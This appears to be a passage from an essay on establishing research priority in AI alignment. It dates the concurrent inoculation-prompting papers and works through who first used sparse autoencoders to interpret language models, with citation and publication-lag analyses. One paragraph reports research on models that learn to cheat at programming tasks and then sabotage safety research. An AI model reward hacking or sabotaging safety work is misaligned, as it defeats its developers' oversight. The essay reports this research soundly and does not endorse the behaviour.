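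Each paper cites the other as concurrent work. Wichers and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues in the 27 October version of their paper, and Anthropic's post from eleven days earlier has the same acknowledgment. Wichers and colleagues also thank Tan for suggesting the name when they discovered that both teams were testing the same idea. Tan and colleagues thank Marks for feedback. Without these notes, someone searching for the earliest use of the name might credit Tan's team with the idea as well as the name, or suspect borrowing because Marks had read a draft.

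According to the announcement, the teams learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense, but early enough to agree on a name and a release date. Both teams have an interest in this account, but members of each answered questions under the post, and the two papers' acknowledgments are consistent with it. The account is better evidence of concurrent invention than citations could provide. Because the teams chose the release date together, they would have the same date even if one had finished months earlier, so the order of the papers can't establish who had the idea first.

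The idea is also older than the two October papers. In February 2025, the paper that introduced emergent misalignment reported an experiment in which the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the resulting model did not become misaligned. Wichers and colleagues cite it as having already shown that inoculation prompting prevents emergent misalignment, and Tan was one of its authors. The February paper therefore has priority by about eight months for the claim that asking for a bad behaviour during training can stop it from spreading, while the October papers share priority for the claim that this works as a general technique.

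Anthropic's own use of the technique is harder to date. In November 2025, it published another paper on models that learn to cheat at programming tasks and then behave worse in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable stopped the worse behaviour, though the model still cheated. In the accompanying blog post, Anthropic wrote that it had "already started making use of this technique in training Claude".

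The statement shows that the use began before the post, but it could have begun the previous week or the previous spring. Roger and Marks had worked on the October paper, so people at Anthropic knew of the idea before it was public, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had trained a commercial model with it. Both October papers tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and left reinforcement learning to future work. That is slight evidence that nobody on either team knew of earlier use in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, though a team that knew might not have been free to say so.

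The publication record would look the same if Anthropic had been using the method since spring. Anthropic has not claimed that it was, and it credits the earlier papers for the name. Without evidence of earlier use, the reasonable entry in a dating record is "in use by November 2025, start unknown".

### Later evidence of earlier work

Evidence that a group had an idea before it published can surface years later, from several kinds of source.

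| Source | What fixes the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The date the lab released it | Descriptions of training are often vague, and labs can revise them |
| Patent application | The patent office's filing date | It usually becomes public only 18 months after filing, and may describe things nobody has tried |
| Court records | Dates on emails and files that the other side can challenge | The parties choose much of what the court sees, and some of it is sealed |
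| Code and training logs | Timestamps on the group's own machines | The group controls the machines |
| Recollections | Nothing, unless a document supports them | Memory is poor and the witness may want the credit |

System cards are the most accessible of these for alignment. A card can show that a lab was using a technique by a certain date, but only the version published on that date is evidence of this. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates why. Anthropic first wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, but stated in a correction dated 24 November that the training data had mixed the public training and test sets. This was an honest, clearly documented correction to a detail, but it shows that a lab's first account of its own training can be wrong even when the lab has all the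 records.

A claim to have had an idea first needs stronger evidence if it is made only after a rival publishes. By then the claimants know which of their many half-formed ideas mattered, and can easily remember a vague suggestion as the finished method. Suppose that when a university's paper comes out, a lab already has the same result in 30% of cases and always says so. In a fifth of the other cases, someone at the lab sincerely but wrongly remembers having had it. For every 100 papers, the lab would then make 44 claims, and 14 of them, almost a third, would be false without anyone lying. Professors can make the same mistake when they recall suggesting a lab's idea in a seminar.

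Proof that a lab had an idea before publishing it should contain the idea itself as well as a date. A training file from March that includes the inoculation instruction probably establishes that the lab had the idea of inoculation prompting by then, but an email from March that mentions "trying different prompts during training" doesn't. The proof is stronger if someone outside the group holds a copy, such as a co-author elsewhere, a conference that received a submission, or a funder. Evaluators with access to a lab's internal systems might be able to confirm publicly when it began using a technique, if the terms of their access allow it.

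A group can also create proof that it had an idea by a certain date without revealing the idea. It writes a description, computes a hash of the file (a short string of characters that, for practical purposes, no other file will produce) and posts the hash publicly. When the group later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description existed when the hash was posted. Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. A group could cheat by posting hashes of fifty guesses and revealing only the one that proved correct, so readers should ask what was in the other files.

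Until there is proof that unpublished work came first, a researcher should credit the idea to the earliest public document and record the competing claim beside it, with the date the claim was first made.

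## A worked case: who first used sparse autoencoders to interpret language models

Sparse autoencoders became a popular tool for interpreting language models after two papers in the autumn of 2023, one from a group of mostly independent and non-profit researchers and one from Anthropic. The method draws on older work, and later papers credit different people for it. The main documents are public, and several of the people involved have written about each other's work, so the evidence is about as strong as it is for any alignment idea.

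### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The neurons that produce these numbers are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

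A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to undo this. It rewrites the activations as a few active features from a long list, then rebuilds the activations from those features. In an example from *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a forum post from June 2023, a model produces the word "prince" because its activations are 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young.

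Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the other autumn paper, calculate the features c and the rebuilt activations x̂ from the original activations x:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

M is a table of numbers with one row for each feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

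‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the total activity of all the features, multiplied by α. It penalizes feature activity, which trains the network to use few features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) defines the method in much the same way, but with separate tables for the two steps.

### The documents in order

In the 1990s, the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding, which describes an image with a few active elements from a large set. They proposed that the brain's visual cortex might use this strategy. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for words. Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to do the same in 2018.

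Yun, Chen, Olshausen and a colleague applied sparse coding to all 12 layers of the language model BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (March 2021). One feature they found responded to "left" in the sense of "departed". A simple classifier using only that feature scored 96.5 out of 100 at telling whether "left" was a verb, about the same as the 96.3 scored by a version of BERT trained for the task.

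In September 2022, Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggested three ways to deal with superposition. One was dictionary learning, the general name for methods like Olshausen and Field's that learn a set of elements.

Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI start-up, posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They first made artificial data from 512 known features and found that a sparse autoencoder could recover them. They then trained autoencoders on a language model with 31 million parameters, but the results looked so different that they couldn't tell whether they had found real features. A weekly digest of forum posts for 12–18 December 2022 lists the report, but Cunningham and colleagues date it to 2023 in their references, the same year as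 their own paper. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) gives the correct year, 2022.

Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint in mid-September 2023. Their features scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than those from older methods, although the advantage nearly vanished in the model's last layer. Removing a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly reduced the model's chance of writing "s" next.

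Anthropic published its paper on its own site about three weeks later. The paper is dated 4 October, while the announcement page, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), is dated 5 October. Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model, with a single layer of 512 neurons, but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had used at most 50 million.

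### Who comes first

The answer depends on how narrowly we state the idea and which documents we count.

| What counts as the idea | arXiv only | With company pages | With forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting word embeddings into sparse features | Faruqui, 2015 | Faruqui, 2015 | Faruqui, 2015 |
| Doing the same inside a modern language model | Yun, March 2021 | Yun, March 2021 | Yun, March 2021 |
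| Proposing dictionary learning as a remedy for superposition | Anthropic, September 2022 | Anthropic, September 2022 | Anthropic, September 2022 |
| Training a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations | Cunningham, September 2023 | Cunningham, September 2023 | Conjecture, December 2022 |
| Reporting interpretable features from such an autoencoder | Cunningham, September 2023 | Cunningham, September 2023 | Smith, July 2023 |

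Logan Smith, who co-wrote the Cunningham preprint, announced on a forum on 5 July that he had tentatively found more than 600 such features in a small model. The table covers only works that these groups cite or link to, so it may have missed an earlier one.

Adding company pages doesn't change the result here, because Anthropic's paper came out after the preprint. But in a corpus that included company pages and conference papers but not preprints, Anthropic would come first in the last two rows. The conference version of the preprint is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites this version with the date October 2023. Anyone who relied on that date would miss that the preprint came out three weeks before Anthropic's paper.

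The hardest question is whether Yun and colleagues had the same idea as the later groups. Both minimised almost the same quantity, reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features. But Yun and colleagues' program searched for the best combination of features separately for each set of activations, whereas an autoencoder calculates it in one step.

Bricken and colleagues regard that difference as important. They tried several search methods but chose the autoencoder because it copes better with very large datasets and because they worried that a search could find features the language model cannot use. They also describe Yun's set of features as "undercomplete", meaning smaller than the number of dimensions, whereas Yun and colleagues write that it is typically larger. Perhaps Bricken and colleagues were comparing it with the 9,216 dimensions of all 12 layers together, because Yun and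 colleagues learned one set for the whole model.

Yun and colleagues were probably the first to show that sparse features can make a language model's activity readable. Conjecture made the first public attempt to do this with sparse autoencoders, the tool that people now use, and Smith had the first public success.

### Lab, university or neither

The counting rules give these results for the four main documents. The fractional row splits an author's share equally among their institutions.

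| Rule | Yun, 2021 | Conjecture, 2022 | Cunningham, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | Berkeley, Facebook, New York University | Conjecture | EleutherAI, Apollo Research, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre | Anthropic |
| Fractional, by author | Berkeley 0.625, Facebook 0.25, New York University 0.125 | Conjecture 1 | EleutherAI 0.4, Apollo 0.2, MATS 0.1, Bristol 0.1, none given 0.2 | Anthropic 1 |
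| First author | Berkeley | Conjecture | EleutherAI and MATS | Anthropic |
| Last author | Facebook and New York University | Conjecture | Apollo | Anthropic |

If Yun and colleagues had the idea first, it came mostly from a university, with help from a company. The last-author rule splits the credit evenly between Facebook and New York University because Yann LeCun, the last author, worked at both.

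On the narrower definitions, Conjecture's report comes first, and Conjecture was neither a frontier lab nor a university. A study that sorts everything into industry and academia would count the report as industry work, which readers could easily take to mean work by a lab like Anthropic. The authors had left Conjecture by June 2023, and Sharkey was at Apollo Research by September. Coding him by his later employer would move part of the credit to Apollo, which had nothing to do with the report.

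Credit for the Cunningham preprint goes mainly to non-profits. EleutherAI, an open research group, lists *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* among its own papers, and a tracker that searches acknowledgments would also find MATS. The result of the first-author rule depends on the version, because the preprint lists Hoagy Cunningham first and the conference paper lists Robert Huben, who gave no affiliation on the preprint. Another author appears as "Logan Riggs" on one version and "Logan Smith" on the other, so a program that matches names would probably count him as two people.

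### What the references record

| Later work | Olshausen and Field | Yun | Conjecture | Cunningham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun, 2021 | Not cited, though Olshausen is a co-author | | | |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Cited | Apparently not cited | | |
| Cunningham, 2023 | Cited | Cited as similar | Cited as the work they build on | |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Olshausen thanked for comments | Cited | Cited, with explicit credit | Cited as parallel work |

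In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that the Conjecture team "deserve credit" for focusing on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic was exploring as one of several approaches. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that same year that the Conjecture report motivated their work.

A database of papers would omit most of these links, because the Conjecture report and Anthropic's paper are web pages. The only links left among the works in the table would run from Olshausen and Field and from Yun to the Cunningham preprint. A main path analysis would then trace the preprint to Yun, whose work the preprint's authors call similar, and miss the Conjecture report they built on. The link from Olshausen and Field to Yun would also be missing, although the same person worked on both.

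Anthropic's description of the report also needs checking against the original. Bricken and colleagues write that the Conjecture team used a one-layer model, but the December report describes a six-layer model. The Anthropic team may have been thinking of a later update.

### Priority and citation counts

Comparing citation counts fairly requires first merging duplicate records of the same paper. Some papers cite the September preprint under Cunningham's name, and others cite the conference version under Huben's. Suppose a database lists 900 citations for Anthropic's paper, 700 for the preprint and 300 for the conference version. Anthropic's paper appears to be the most cited, but merging the other two records gives a total of 1,000.

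No cleaned citation count seems to exist for all these works. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar totals are easy to look up but change weekly, so anyone who uses them should record the date and database and search for both first authors.

Links between forum posts give some dated evidence of who read the Conjecture report. At least 24 posts linked to it up to April 2024, 16 of them before Anthropic's paper appeared. The posts include summaries and job advertisements, but also replications, so some readers were clearly working on the method well before the two autumn papers.

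The introductions of later papers also credit different earlier work, so the history a reader learns depends on which one they read. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) opens by citing *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Conjecture report and both 2023 papers, but not Yun. Other papers start with Olshausen and Field, include Yun and omit the Conjecture report.

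### Evidence that the idea moved

The best-documented transmission is from Conjecture to the Cunningham group. Sharkey worked on both projects and later wrote that he had supervised the second. In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reported successfully repeating the experiments on artificial data, and its authors thanked Sharkey for answering questions. Because Conjecture's code was proprietary, they had to write their own, which they shared publicly.

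Conjecture also took an idea from Anthropic. The Conjecture team open their report by explaining that Anthropic's recent results on superposition motivated them to look for a method. Anthropic had already suggested dictionary learning in general, so Conjecture contributed by trying a particularly simple form of it and showing that it worked on artificial data.

It's less clear whether Conjecture's work influenced Anthropic's choice of the autoencoder. The two groups were in contact. The Conjecture team thanked Trenton Bricken, later first author on Anthropic's paper, for comments on their report. According to the replication post, he was at Anthropic by June 2023 and had also repeated the experiments. Anthropic's statement of contributions credits him with first implementing sparse autoencoders there and arguing for them.

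Despite that sequence, other evidence suggests that Bricken did not take the method from Conjecture. He had already published a paper on a related kind of autoencoder in 2022, and the Conjecture team tested its findings in an appendix. Somebody from Anthropic also commented under the report that the company had recently been working on "very similar things", including training autoencoders on artificial data and on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In a later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Jermyn and colleagues recall starting with an easier problem than language models, which fits this account.

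So Anthropic probably had the basic method before the report came out. The comment doesn't mention training an autoencoder on a language model, which the Conjecture team had already tried. Their report may have encouraged Anthropic to concentrate on autoencoders, but no public evidence shows how much. Sharkey himself estimates that the report saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. He calls the two 2023 papers parallel works that used the method in his report.

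Cunningham's group and Anthropic also read each other's work before publication. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on a draft of their preprint. Bricken and colleagues thank four of the preprint's five authors. Even so, neither group could have relied on the other's finished paper for most of its experiments.

### Testing the result

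#### Missing citations

The first test is how many citations would have to be missing to reverse a conclusion. Suppose the Conjecture report has 150 citations and Anthropic's paper has 900, and that 90% of the papers that draw on Anthropic's paper cite it. An estimated 900 ÷ 0.9, or 1,000, papers then draw on Anthropic's paper. The same number would draw on the Conjecture report if only 150 ÷ 1,000, or 15%, of the papers that did so cited it.

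If the true rate is above 15%, Anthropic's paper is still the larger influence. That threshold rises to 30% if half of the references to Anthropic's paper are made only out of courtesy and all the references to the report reflect real influence. Rates that low are possible for forum posts, but nobody seems to have measured them.

This test needs cleaned citation counts before it can be used on the actual case, and it applies only to influence on later authors. The references and acknowledgments from the 2022 and 2023 groups already record the influence among those groups, so dividing by a recording rate would tell us nothing more about it.

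#### Publication lag

The lag test can use the real dates. Anthropic had a result before a rival if its publication lag was longer than the rival's by more than the gap between their public dates. Suppose that, before seeing the dates, we had no reason to expect either side to be ahead. Using the lag model, the chance that Anthropic was first is

P = Φ((D − g) / s)

Here g is the gap in months, D is how much longer Anthropic's average lag is, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two lags. The table uses the invented lags from the earlier model, so only the gaps are real.

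| Rival's document | Gap before Anthropic's paper | Chance Anthropic was first if both average 3 months | Chance if Anthropic averages 8 months and the rival 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture report | 9.6 months | Under 0.1% | 15% |
| Smith's post | 3.0 months | 15% | 67% |
| Cunningham preprint | 0.6 months | 42% | 84% |

We can be fairly confident that Conjecture trained an autoencoder on a language model before Anthropic did. If Anthropic was first, its lag between training and publication must have been nearly ten months longer than Conjecture's, and nothing in the comment under the report suggests that Anthropic had already tried a language model.

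Smith's lead is much less secure. If he posted his features within days of finding them and Anthropic took more than about three months to publish, Anthropic had interpretable features first. Such a delay seems quite possible for a paper with 24 authors and interactive displays of features from 90 autoencoders, but Anthropic hasn't published the date of its first success. The two autumn papers appeared three weeks apart, which is too close to show who had the result first.

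We have one measured lag between doing the work and releasing it, from the Conjecture team. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge write in their follow-up slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, that they did the work mainly in January and February 2023. They released the slides on 30 April through *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, which describes the update as "very small and scrappy". Even a team that favoured quick, unpolished publication took two months or more to release a few slides. One case is too few to estimate an average, and there is no equivalent date for Anthropic.

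### Checks outside the reference list

Acknowledgments were the most useful extra source here because they showed that people had read drafts before publication, although they didn't show when. A dated copy of the draft Bricken read, with his comments, would help settle what he learned from it.

Code is useful evidence of copying when it contains an unusual choice that two groups are unlikely to make independently. The Conjecture team divided the penalty for active features by the total number of features. Sharkey later called this "pretty silly" because it made the right settings harder to find, and he believes Smith spotted the problem. If the same division appeared in Anthropic's earliest code, it would be good evidence of copying. Its absence would prove little, since someone who copied the method might have corrected it. Conjecture's code was proprietary, but the formula in its report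 is enough for this comparison.

Interviews could fill some of the remaining gaps. Sharkey and Bricken are the obvious people to start with, and both should get the same questions:

1. When did you first train a sparse autoencoder on any network, and when on a language model?
2. What file, message or draft shows the date?
3. What had you read or heard about the other group's work by then?
4. Did that change what you did next, and how?
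5. Who else was there and might remember it differently?

The interviewer should collect both sets of answers before showing either person what the other wrote. The interviewer should also avoid asking one person when they "had the idea" and the other when they "heard about" it, because that wording assumes the idea passed from the first to the second.

### Choosing the wording

It is easy to misdescribe how the Conjecture report relates to Anthropic's work. During a later review of forum posts, a reader seems to have described it as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey pointed out that the dates made this impossible, and the reader apologised and changed the description to an early paper that Anthropic "then built on". That is better but still stronger than the evidence supports, because Anthropic was already training autoencoders and describes the two efforts as parallel.

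| What the evidence shows | Suitable wording | Example from this case |
|---|---|---|
| No older public document turned up in a recorded search | "Earliest public statement found" | Conjecture, for training a sparse autoencoder on a language model |
| A dated record shows earlier private work | "Was working on it by" | Anthropic, by the date of the comment under Conjecture's report |
| The second group had read the first group's work | "Knew of" | Anthropic and the Conjecture report |
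| Both groups were already at work and were in contact | "Developed in parallel, with contact" | Anthropic and the Cunningham group |
| Both groups had the result before any contact | "Independently" | None shown |
| The later authors acknowledge a debt | "Built on" | The Cunningham group and the Conjecture report |
| The later group had no such work of its own, and specific details carried over | "Taken from" | None shown between separate groups |

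Conjecture's influence is clearest in the Cunningham preprint, but even there "taken from" would be misleading, because Sharkey helped write both the preprint and Conjecture's earlier report. Conjecture may have influenced Anthropic more than the public record suggests, but a stronger word than "knew of" would require a dated draft or early code.
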